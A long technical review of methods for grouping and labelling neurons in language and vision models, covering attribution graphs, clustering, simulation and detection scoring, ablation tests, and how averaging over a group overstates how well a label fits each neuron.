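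Finally, the groups don't reproduce the activations exactly, and no label describes what is left over. Even a small remainder can matter, because factorization minimizes the total squared error and so tends to capture common or strong patterns first. If omitting one pattern adds 100 to the squared error on one token in 10,000, it adds only 0.01 per token on average, which is less than if omitting another adds 0.02 on every token. The algorithm would therefore drop the rare pattern first, even if the model's output on that one token depended on it entirely.

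## Describing a group by what triggers it and what it does to the output

Most labels described so far come from the inputs on which a neuron or group is most active. These inputs show where the activity occurs, but not which earlier words caused it or which later words it makes more likely. Suppose a language model is given the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", followed by "Answer:". A neuron might be active on "Answer:" because "Dallas" came earlier, and might raise the probability of "Austin". An explainer given this text with only "Answer:" highlighted could easily label the neuron a detector of that word.

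*ADAG* labels groups by their causes and effects instead. Its developers, at Stanford University and Transluce, first measured how far away these causes and effects are in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer and found the 20 web excerpts that most activated each one. They then used gradients to divide each activation among the preceding tokens. The eight nearest tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers.

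A neuron can also affect predictions at later positions. For each position in 100 documents, the researchers found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the prediction of the next token. In the first layer, more than half of these neurons were at an earlier position than the prediction.

Both measurements leave out the token that marks the beginning of the text. In later layers, that token receives most of the attribution, so the eight-token result describes less than half of the total there. The result also doesn't show that labels based on top-activating inputs are worse, because an explainer can read more than eight words of an excerpt and may guess the cause. The ADAG experiments don't compare the two kinds of label directly.

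### From a prompt to an attribution graph

The procedure starts with a set of similar prompts, such as questions about state capitals. For each prompt, it adds up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and estimates how much each neuron contributed to this total, $T$:

$$\alpha = a\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial a}$$

If a neuron's activation $a$ is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. The procedure keeps neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of the total, so it would keep this one if the total were 100.

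Ordinary gradients can count the same contribution twice. If a network multiplies 2 by 3, multiplying each factor by its gradient attributes 6 to both, for a total of 12 when the product is only 6. The procedure therefore halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two values. It also treats each non-linear function as multiplication by a constant that is fixed for a given prompt. With these changes, the attributions within a layer add up to the logit they are meant to explain.

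The same method estimates how much each neuron contributed to the neurons after it. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, neurons and possible next tokens. Researchers usually simplify such graphs by hand, combining nodes with similar roles into groups called supernodes. They look at the inputs that activate each node most and at the tokens it promotes or suppresses most directly. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), this can take one to two hours per graph.

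### Two vectors for each neuron

To automate the grouping, *ADAG* computes an attribution profile for every neuron it keeps. The profile consists of two vectors. One is the input attribution, which has a number for each token in the prompt:

$$I_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The other is the output contribution, which has a number for each of the five likely next tokens:

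$$O_j = a\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial a}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the logit of token $j$. A positive number means that the neuron promotes the token, and a negative one means that it suppresses it.

The five output contributions add up to the attribution $\alpha$, which the selection step uses to decide whether to keep the neuron. This is a weakness because contributions with opposite signs can cancel. A neuron that raises "Austin" by 1 and lowers "Texas" by 1 has a total of 0, so the procedure discards it even though it helps the model choose between the two answers.

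Two neurons belong together if both their triggers and their effects are similar. Let $r$ be the cosine similarity of their input vectors and $c$ that of their output vectors. The procedure replaces negative values with zero, which gives $r^+$ and $c^+$, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s=\frac{2\,r^+c^+}{r^++c^+}$$

If both values are zero, so is $s$. Here are three invented neurons, with only two tokens in each vector:

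| Neuron | Input attribution for "capital" and "Dallas" | Output contribution to "Austin" and "Texas" |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Q | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| R | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

P and Q have identical triggers, so $r$ is 1, but they have nearly opposite effects, so $c$ is −0.8. Replacing −0.8 with zero makes the harmonic mean of $r$ and $c$ zero. For P and R, both similarities are 0.8, and so is the harmonic mean. The clustering algorithm is therefore more likely to join P with R than with Q.

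An ordinary average would separate them less clearly. The average for P and Q is 0.1. Rescaling it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 gives 0.55, which would make P and Q look moderately similar. The graphs of Hod and colleagues ignore signs, so they could even connect such a pair strongly.

Two neurons with a similarity of zero can still end up in the same group, because they may both resemble a third neuron or have similar effects on another prompt. The procedure averages $s$ over all the prompts for which it kept both neurons, which can favour rare pairs. Two neurons kept together on only one prompt get a similarity of 1 if they match perfectly there, while a pair that matches perfectly on 49 prompts and not at all on one gets 0.98.

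### How well the neurons separate

Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose. They tested several versions on the state-capitals prompts. The table shows the results for 64 groups:

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negative values set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
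| Ordinary mean, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| K-means on the combined vectors | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on the combined vectors | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The variation in size is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. This variation would be about 7.9 if one group contained nearly every neuron, and the last method comes close to that. The harmonic mean avoids this and almost never groups neurons with opposite effects. But the last column counts only pairs that disagree on every possible next token, so it excludes a pair that disagrees on four out of five.

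Most of the improvement over the last two methods comes from comparing triggers and effects separately. The harmonic mean improves little on the ordinary mean with negative values set to zero. With that ordinary mean, a different version of spectral clustering raised the silhouette score to 0.27, but the groups varied much more in size.

Even the groups from the harmonic mean are not well separated. Their silhouette score is 0.19 on a scale that goes up to 1, and with 16 groups it is only 0.07. The measures also use the same vectors as the clustering, so a good score shows that the clustering worked, but not that the model uses the groups as units. The procedure does not determine the right number of groups. The researchers used 64 for state capitals and 256 for addition.

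### Labels from a person and from a model

To describe a group, *ADAG* averages the members' input vectors and, separately, their output vectors. It then gives each average the label with the best simulator score, as Transluce's platform does for single neurons.

Transluce had trained versions of Llama to explain and simulate inputs. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, does both. A larger model then condenses the two winning descriptions into a label of one to three words.

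The researchers tested the descriptions on eight groups that people had selected by hand for the Dallas question. An expert received the same information as the explainer and wrote descriptions of the same groups. For inputs, the simulator's scores averaged 0.779 for the person and 0.774 for the model. For outputs, the averages were 0.648 and 0.812. The table shows how far the model's score was above or below the person's for each group:

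| Group | Difference for inputs | Difference for outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | +0.16 | +0.34 |
| state | +0.05 | +0.33 |
| say a capital | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| say a location | −0.08 | +0.19 |
| location | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Texas | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| capital | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| say Austin | −0.23 | 0 |

The person and the model each described inputs better for four groups. The model described outputs better for seven groups and tied with the person on one. The researchers conclude that the model is about as good as a person at describing inputs and vastly better at describing outputs.

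That conclusion is too strong, because the model's score is for the best of 20 attempts. If the scores of single attempts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.09, the best of 20 would on average score about 0.17 higher than a typical attempt, which is as large as the model's advantage on outputs. The person's input descriptions may even be better than the model's typical attempt, since the best of the model's 20 attempts only matched them. The researchers also report that input descriptions improved substantially when they increased the number of attempts from 5 to 20.

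The scorer is also a language model. For outputs, the same model writes and interprets the descriptions, so it may interpret its own phrasing better than a person's. The simulator is also tested on the same prompts used to write the descriptions, so a description can score well by listing particular cities and states, even if nothing in it applies to new prompts. A fairer test would give the person and the model the same number of attempts, score their descriptions on new prompts and include human judges.

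The test also doesn't show how well the model describes groups from the clustering algorithm, because people chose the eight groups it used. The simulator scores only the long descriptions, so the short labels that readers see in the graph go unscored.

The appendix contains two sets of short labels for the 64 groups, and many don't match. For example, group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one set and "state tokens" in the other. Some of the longer input descriptions are also plainly wrong. The description for a group associated with Dallas gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

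### Removing the labelled groups

Ablation provides a check that doesn't depend on a simulator. Before any ablation, the model's probability of answering "Austin" to the Dallas question is 96.5%. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowers this to 52.7% and raises the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" has a greater effect, raising the probability of "Texas" to 93.4%.

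These two results fit an explanation that researchers had reached by hand, in which the model first identifies the state and then its capital. The model partly loses track of the state without the first group, while without the second it still finds the state but doesn't go on to the capital. On two other questions, ablating the second group likewise makes the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento" and, with near certainty, "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta".

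The evidence for groups tied to a particular state is less consistent. Removing "Los Angeles California" leaves "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so that group matters much less to its question than the Dallas group does to its own. For the Dallas question, 22 of the 25 groups in the results leave "Austin" between 94.1% and 98.4% when removed. Effects this small provide little evidence about whether a label is accurate.

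A short label can leave out much of what a group suppresses. Removing "not[southern capitals]" raises "Austin" to 98.4%, as the label suggests. But on the question about Georgia, the same ablation raises "Georgia" and leaves "Atlanta" at 26.6%, compared with about 34% after removing several groups that hardly matter. The longer description explains this because it includes state names among the tokens the group suppresses.

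In Qwen3 32B, a larger model, removing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduces the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The researchers interpret the group as representing capitals in general. That is plausible, but a reader with only the label wouldn't expect the group to affect "Austin".

On addition, individual groups have little effect on the output. For 18 + 24, removing any one group or doubling its activations leaves 42 as the most likely answer, with a probability of at least 70.3%. Several groups still have sensible patterns of activity, such as one that is active mainly when the sum is near 42 or 142.

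In a separate test, steering some groups changed how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe advice.

These tests mainly lack a comparison with random groups from the same graph. As in NeurFlow, every neuron in the graph was chosen for its estimated effect on the output, so removing a random selection might also make "Austin" less likely. Without this comparison, the best evidence that the groups are meaningful is the kind of error that removing them causes, such as naming the state instead of its capital.

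### Labels from outputs alone

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to describe what a neuron or feature does to the output without first tracing a graph. One multiplies the feature's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to convert its final values into logits, which shows the tokens that the feature most directly promotes or suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random texts and records which logits change most. An explainer then writes a label from the tokens that either method finds.

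They compared these labels with ones based on top-activating inputs, using two tests. A label passes the input test, which is like the one Shafran and colleagues used, if sentences written to fit it activate the feature more on average than neutral sentences do. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random ones separately while the model generated text. A language model judge then read the label and chose which of the three sets of text it described, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

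Labels from top-activating inputs generally did better on the input test, and labels from outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the sources usually worked best on both tests. These results support ADAG's use of two separate descriptions, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested single neurons and sparse autoencoder features rather than groups.

They compared the input and output labels of 100 features, considering only labels that passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they described different aspects that together gave a fuller picture. For another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One feature was active on texts about business competition and promoted words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and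 "bidding war", which neither label would indicate by itself.

Output labels take little compute, at most two passes through the model, and they can describe features for which nobody has found an activating input. But they work only for effects that words in the model's vocabulary can express. A feature that tracks position in a sentence would be hard to describe this way. The direct method also did worse in early layers, where much of a feature's effect passes through later layers. ADAG's gradients include these indirect effects, but only for the prompts researchers supply.

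The direct method extends easily to groups, and Shafran and colleagues used it to label their weighted groups in later layers. But if a group contains neurons with opposite effects, their output vectors can cancel out when added, leaving little to describe. ADAG separates such neurons, which would help with output labels too.

### Labels from the path to an activation

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) also trace causes and effects in *Circuit Insights*, but for single features of a transcoder, a network that imitates a feed-forward layer using a few active features out of many. Their method, CircuitLens, finds the earlier tokens that contributed strongly to a feature's activation through the model's attention heads, and hides the rest of the text from the explainer. It also lets the model generate 15 more tokens and highlights those that the feature helped to produce.

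One feature was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, which seem to have little in common. Its main effect was to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label written from the inputs alone would probably have been a vague one about prepositions or verbs.

Whereas ADAG groups neurons with similar profiles, CircuitLens groups the inputs that activate one feature. For each input, it lists the components that contributed to the feature's activation, then measures how much the lists overlap. For example, {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} share two of four components, so their overlap is 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups inputs with similar lists, and the explainer describes each group, then combines the descriptions. In Gemma-2-2B, features had an average of 1.05 groups of inputs in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7.

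The two approaches could complement each other. ADAG puts each neuron in one group, even if it activates for different reasons on different prompts. Splitting the neuron's inputs first would let it belong to a different group for each of its roles, much as NeurFlow splits a neuron's image patches before grouping neurons.

A second method, WeightLens, needs neither a dataset nor an explainer. It uses the weights to find tokens that should activate a feature, then runs the model on those tokens and keeps the ones that do. But it produced validated descriptions for only 25% to 59% of features, depending on the model, because many features respond to context rather than to particular tokens.

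All the labels in the study, including those from earlier methods, scored poorly at predicting a feature's effect on the output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy and suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead. The ADAG ablations show that intervening on groups can help, as with the Dallas question, but that some groups are as replaceable as single features, which was the case for addition.

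### Other replacements for manual grouping

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) group transcoder features in an attribution graph by how they respond to variations on the original prompt. They ask a language model for four or five variations and record where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign the feature a role and a name. If its activation peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the variations, it is named after that word. If it peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular content word, the rules treat it as promoting that word. Features with the same role and name form a group.

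One feature looked like a detector of "is" on the Dallas prompt. On the variations, it was also active on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so its name under the rules is "Say (capital)". This addresses the problem from the start of this section, and every decision can be traced to a rule. People still choose the thresholds, and Birardi and Paulo didn't measure how much the groups change when the thresholds do.

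Their test is more demanding than ablation. They suppress the groups for one state and amplify those for another, then check whether the model names the second state's capital. With Dallas as the target and the 49 other states as starting points, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and hand-made groups 38 times. Random features from the same layers never succeeded, and the most influential features in the graph succeeded at most six times, so influence alone doesn't explain the result.

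The comparison with hand-made groups is less informative than it looks. Hand-made groups existed only for the Dallas graph, so both conditions used automatic groups for the other state. The hand-made groups also contained only 21 features, while the automatic ones contained 458, many of which may be unnecessary.

Success rates also depended heavily on the subject. The automatic groups redirected 72.8% of answers across all pairs of states, 77.8% for characters and the authors of their books, 41.7% for products and company founders, and only 18.9% for paintings and painters. A swap counted as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked, after a search for the best strength. Under the same procedure, the random features never exceeded 7.6%.

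Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model describes each feature based on five top-activating texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. It starts with the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, then merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

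On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, a language model had to use a group's description to pick out one of the group's features from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, 66.6% for the human groups and 22.1% for random groups. But the automatic groups were formed from those same feature descriptions, which gives them an advantage. When the model had to identify texts that activate a group, it did about equally well for automatic groups (81.7%) and human groups (81.8%), compared with 54.7% for random groups.

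Sorting every feature raised the score on the first test to 93.4%, but this may be partly because the test became easier. The wrong options come from features that belong to no group. As the method groups more of the relevant features, those left over are less relevant and easier to reject.

For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. Top-activating inputs and promoted tokens can therefore be enough to recover a familiar structure, despite the distant causes and effects that ADAG's developers measured. The method does not use information about where a feature is active in the prompt or which features influence each other. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found.

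## What a group's description leaves out about its members

A group's label describes what its neurons do together. *ADAG*, for example, averages the neurons' attribution profiles before labelling the group. Averaging suppresses whatever the neurons don't share, so a label that fits the average well can still be a bad description of every neuron in the group.

### How averaging raises a label's score

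Suppose each neuron's activation is the sum of a signal that the whole group shares, with variance 1, and individual variation, with variance 4. The individual variation is independent of the signal and of the individual variation in other neurons. Each neuron's activation then has variance 5. If a label predicts the signal perfectly, its correlation with a neuron's activation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The label accounts for only a fifth of the activation's variance, because that share is the square of the correlation.

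In the average of $n$ neurons, the signal still has a variance of 1, because it is the same in all of them. The individual variations partly cancel, and the variance of their average is $4/n$. The covariance between the label's prediction and the average is 1, so the correlation is

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{1+4/n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/n}}$$

| Neurons in the group | Correlation with the average | Share of the average's variance | Share of each neuron's variance |
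|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 50% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.93 | 86% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 96% | 20% |

Adding neurons improves the label's score for the average without improving its fit to any of them.

A more general formula doesn't depend on this invented signal. A label's covariance with the average always equals the mean of its covariances with the members. If every neuron has the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average has standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$, then

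$$r_{\text{avg}}=\bar r\times\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the label's mean correlation with the members. The factor $\sigma/\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ depends only on the neurons, not on the label. It is 1 for 25 identical neurons, about 2.1 in the example above, and 5 for 25 uncorrelated neurons. The less alike the members are, the more the score for the average overstates how well the label fits them.

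### Noise or a second function

A neuron's individual variation isn't random, because a trained network normally computes the same activation every time it receives the same input. The variation can still be noise in practice if later layers don't use it, or if it cancels out when they add the neurons together. In that case, the average describes the group's contribution better than any single neuron does, and nothing is lost by leaving out the individual variation.

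The variation can also come from a second function of a polysemantic neuron. Suppose 1% of images contain lipstick, and 25 neurons all respond to it. Each neuron also responds to a concept of its own, such as wild boars, which appears independently in 4% of images. Each concept adds 1 to the neuron's activation. The variance is 0.0099 for lipstick and 0.0384 for the other concept, a ratio of about 1 to 4, so the label "lipstick" again has a correlation of 0.45 with each neuron and 0.93 with the average. Yet about four fifths of the images that activate a neuron contain no lipstick. When a boar activates one of the 25 neurons, the group's average is 0.04, compared with at least 1 for lipstick, so the boars never appear among the group's top-activating inputs.

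An intervention can distinguish noise from a second function, which the correlations can't do because they are the same in both cases. A researcher could apply the causal score of Bills and colleagues, which replaces real activations with predicted ones, to each member of the group. If the network gets worse at recognizing boars, the label has left out something the network uses. If nothing changes, the variation may be noise, or another neuron may be compensating.

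### Simulation, detection and generation

Researchers mostly score labels automatically, and the scores differ in which errors they detect. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns rather than the quality of the label. Simulation is also expensive. EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices, simulating a million sparse autoencoder features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000, compared with $2,540 for a simpler test called detection. This difference matters for projects that label features in such numbers, like *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

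In detection, a language model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages that don't activate it. But random passages are easy to reject, so they rarely reveal that a label is too broad. For example, the label "the word stop" from the opening section is too broad because the feature activates only after "don't" or "won't", but few random passages contain "stop" at all. EleutherAI suggests using passages that activate similar features as harder counterexamples.

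Detection also doesn't test whether a label identifies the right words within a passage. A variant called fuzzing highlights words, sometimes the wrong ones, and asks the model which passages are highlighted correctly. In EleutherAI's experiments, the model completely failed to recognize the wrong highlights, possibly because the task was too hard. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61, so these tests are related but not interchangeable.

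In generation scoring, a language model writes ten new texts that fit the label, and the score is the number that activate the feature. This can expose a label that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow. If a feature activates on both "don't stop" and "won't stop" but the label mentions only "don't stop", every new text may still activate the feature. A low score may also be due to the model that wrote the texts rather than to the label.

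### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 ways of scoring these two errors. It illustrates the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on pets.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Intersection over union |
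|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share is the same for "pet" and "animal", and the second is the same for "pet" and "dog". Only the intersection over union gives the correct label the highest score.

To test each calculation on real neurons, the researchers started with a correct record of which inputs contain a concept. They randomly deleted half the entries to make the concept too narrow, or added as many wrong entries as there were right ones to make it too broad. A reliable calculation should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 calculations passed, including correlation and intersection over union.

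Even correlation failed when the researchers calculated it on a sample drawn half from the neuron's strongest inputs and half from random ones. When the concept became too broad, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% when they sampled all inputs evenly. Bills and colleagues had scored their GPT-2 labels on similar half-and-half samples, which helps explain why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among the labels with the best scores.

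Scores based on generated inputs have the opposite weakness and can't detect labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as responding to one concept or another, so a label that names only one of them is too narrow. A group's label is too narrow for its members in the same way, which makes this weakness especially relevant to groups. In the invented lipstick group, every neuron would activate on every generated image of lipstick, so the label would get a perfect score for each neuron even though it leaves out four fifths of the images that activate that neuron. The concept-detection score used by Shafran and colleagues also relies on generated sentences, so it would probably miss the same error.

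### The interpretability illusion

A label can also seem accurate because researchers look at too few inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, in which a neuron appears to encode one simple concept but encodes something far more complex. Foote (2024) explains in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly suggest a simple label, while examples with lower activations reveal other behaviours.

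The illusion arises partly because common text datasets contain only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a hypothesis about a neuron needs testing on several datasets. The illusion also occurs for linear combinations of activations, including weighted groups, so grouping neurons doesn't remove the problem.

EleutherAI found a related effect in labels for sparse autoencoder features. When the explainer was given only the most strongly activating examples, its labels were too narrow and scored worse than labels based on examples from the whole activation range. Feldhus and Kopf also mention that a neuron may represent different concepts at different levels of activation, which top examples alone could not reveal.

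### Asking people about all inputs

Human evaluations have the same weakness if people see only a neuron's top images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) instead estimates each label's correlation with the neuron across ImageNet's whole validation set. Having three people check every image would have cost about $600 per label, but the researchers reduced this to $0.72 by showing each of 90 images to two people.

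They more often chose images that were likely to affect the correlation, then gave those images less weight to correct for the uneven selection. An image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. They also had to allow for mistakes, because people answered incorrectly about 13% of the time. For a rare concept, even a small error rate can produce more false matches than true ones.

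The study covered 100 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, with labels from five methods. The average correlations were low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.19. The best method, Linear Explanations, is fitted to the whole range of activations. Two methods based on large language models scored 0.12, and the researchers suspect that these methods' labels were too specific because they focused on the images that activate each neuron most strongly.

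These figures may understate the quality of the labels, since rating errors reduce correlations. The comparison between methods may also be biased, because the winning method, Linear Explanations, was built with SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, and the researchers used the same model to select images and help combine the ratings. Linear Explanations still came first when they combined the ratings without SigLIP, but they still used SigLIP to select the images.

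A label's low correlations with single neurons would be easy to miss when looking only at the group's average. Suppose a label has a correlation of 0.19 with each of 25 neurons, and the neurons have nothing in common except the signal the label describes. The label accounts for less than 4% of each neuron's variance, but its correlation with their average is 0.70.

### Verifying a concept with generated images

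*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks proposed concepts by generating new images. Its method, SIEVE, first selects neurons that are much more active on a few images than on most. It clusters similar patches from the 20 images that activate each neuron most strongly and proposes two concepts for each cluster. A text-to-image model then generates images of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the rate was 98% for "Curly Dense Coat" but only 26% for "Small Round Beards".

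In ResNet-50, SIEVE's average rate was 86%, compared with 45% to 58% for earlier methods. But part of this advantage comes from the verification step, which discards concepts that score below the initial average and calculates a new average from the rest. Without this step, the rate was 73%. The selection step also excludes neurons that have no clear preference, which are probably the hardest to label.

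The activation rate is the second share in the pet example, so it favours narrow concepts. Proposing concepts for several clusters makes the method less likely to miss a whole meaning, but the rate doesn't measure how much of the neuron's activity the verified concepts cover. The method also depends on what the text-to-image model can generate. For a network trained on satellite images, the average rate was 75%, and the generated images looked very different from the real ones.

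### Which checks cover groups

Some of these checks already have counterparts for groups:

| Check | Single neurons or features | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | OpenAI | *ADAG*, on groups selected by hand; OpenAI, on weighted combinations |
| Detection | EleutherAI | Patel and colleagues, on groups of features |
| Generated examples | Ji and colleagues | Shafran and colleagues, on weighted groups |
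| Human ratings across all inputs | Oikarinen and colleagues | Apparently none |
| Activation score for each member | Not applicable | Apparently none |

According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI's optimized combinations of neurons had higher simulation scores on average than about 98.5% of single neurons. But a combination's score doesn't measure how well its label fits the individual neurons in it.

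Patel and colleagues came closest to checking a group's members when they tested whether a model could match the group's description to the description of one of its features. But the test compares only descriptions, so if a feature's description leaves out a second meaning, the model can still match the two and the test won't reveal the omission.

### Testing a label on every member

Adding scores for each member to a simulation test would take little extra work. The simulator predicts activations from only the label and the input, so a researcher can compare the same predictions with the group's average activation and with each neuron's activation.

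These three invented groups of 25 neurons show why the average isn't enough:

| Group | Label's correlation with the average | Label's correlation with the members |
|---|---|---|
| Identical neurons | 0.93 | 0.93 for all 25 |
| A shared signal plus individual variation | 0.93 | 0.45 for all 25 |
| Ten neurons that follow the signal exactly and 15 unrelated ones | 0.93 | 1 for ten, 0 for 15 |

The mean of the member scores wouldn't help much either, since it is 0.45 for the second group and 0.40 for the third. With all 25 scores, a researcher would see that the third group contains 15 neurons that don't belong. Comparing each neuron's score under the group label with its score under its own label would also show how much less accurate the group label is.

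The test should include inputs from each member's whole activation range as well as from the whole range of the group's average, because a neuron's strongest inputs can leave that average close to zero, as boars do in the lipstick group. Researchers could reduce the weight of the extra active inputs, as in the crowdsourced study, to keep them from distorting the correlation.

The test should also include random groups, labeled by the same explainer with the same number of attempts. Neurons in a layer may share a minor tendency, such as being slightly more active on long sentences. If this tendency accounts for 5% of each neuron's variance, a label that describes it perfectly has a correlation of 0.22 with one neuron but 0.75 with the average of any 25. A score of 0.75 would then be no evidence that a group differs from a random one.

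Finally, researchers could subtract the group label's prediction from each neuron's activation and ask the explainer to describe the inputs with the largest remainder. If this second label predicts the remainder on new inputs, the neuron does something that the group's label omits. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the remainder might be noise, but OpenAI notes that a neuron could also represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

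### Splitting neurons before grouping them

A different approach is to separate a neuron's meanings before putting it in a group. Foote does this by looking at why a neuron activates. The method multiplies each number the neuron receives by the corresponding weight, but doesn't add up the products. The resulting list, called a neuron embedding, shows which parts of the input produced the activation.

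For example, suppose a neuron has weights (2, 2, 0) and receives inputs (3, 0, 5) for lipstick and (0, 3, 5) for boars. The products are (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0). Both add up to 6, so the activations are equal, but the two lists of products have a cosine similarity of 0. The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.74 because both contain a 5, which the neuron multiplies by 0.

Foote applied this to GPT-2 small with 10,000 texts. For each neuron, the method collects up to 100 examples that reach at least 75% of its maximum activation and merges similar ones into clusters. One neuron had six clusters. Another had almost 50 times as many examples of its common behaviour as of its rare one, so someone who read only 20 examples would probably have missed the rare behaviour. Across the model, clusters based on neuron embeddings were more compact and further apart than clusters based on the original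 inputs. But this doesn't establish that each cluster is a separate meaning, and the number of clusters depends on a distance threshold that Foote chose. The method also misses meanings that appear only below 75% of the maximum activation.

NeuronScope, by Liu and colleagues, splits descriptions rather than inputs. One language model writes a broad description of the texts that strongly activate a neuron, and another breaks that description into simple conditions. The system clusters similar conditions and revises each cluster's label over several rounds, using the label's simulation score as feedback. On average, it found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

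Revision raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. The main comparison is with the same system without revision, so it shows that feedback improves the labels but not whether splitting does. The system also can't recover a meaning that the initial description omits.

Linear Explanations provides more direct evidence that one concept is too few. In an automatic test on ResNet-50, Oikarinen and colleagues found that a version of the method had an average correlation of 0.18 when it used one concept per neuron and 0.29 when it used a weighted combination of about four. A longer description is more flexible, so some improvement is expected, but the size of the gain suggests that single labels leave out a lot.

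If these estimates are roughly right, the neurons in a group of 25 in Llama could have more than 100 meanings in total, while the group's label describes perhaps one meaning per neuron. Any method that assigns each whole neuron to a single group has this problem, however well it chooses the groups. Letting neurons belong to several groups helps, but researchers still need to know which of those groups is relevant to a neuron's activity on a given input.

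One solution would be to group meanings instead of neurons, so that lipstick inputs link a neuron to one group and boar inputs link it to another. NeurFlow does something similar within a single image class. Foote's online tool links each cluster to similar clusters from other neurons, which could be a starting point for grouping meanings in language models. There would be many more units to group, though. By NeuronScope's estimates, a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B would have 64,000 to 79,000 separate meanings.

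Ablation would have to change too. Setting a neuron to zero on every input removes all its meanings at once, so a researcher can't attribute the damage to any one of them. The researcher could instead ablate the neuron only on inputs that fit the meaning being tested, and compare the damage with that from ablating random groups on the same inputs.
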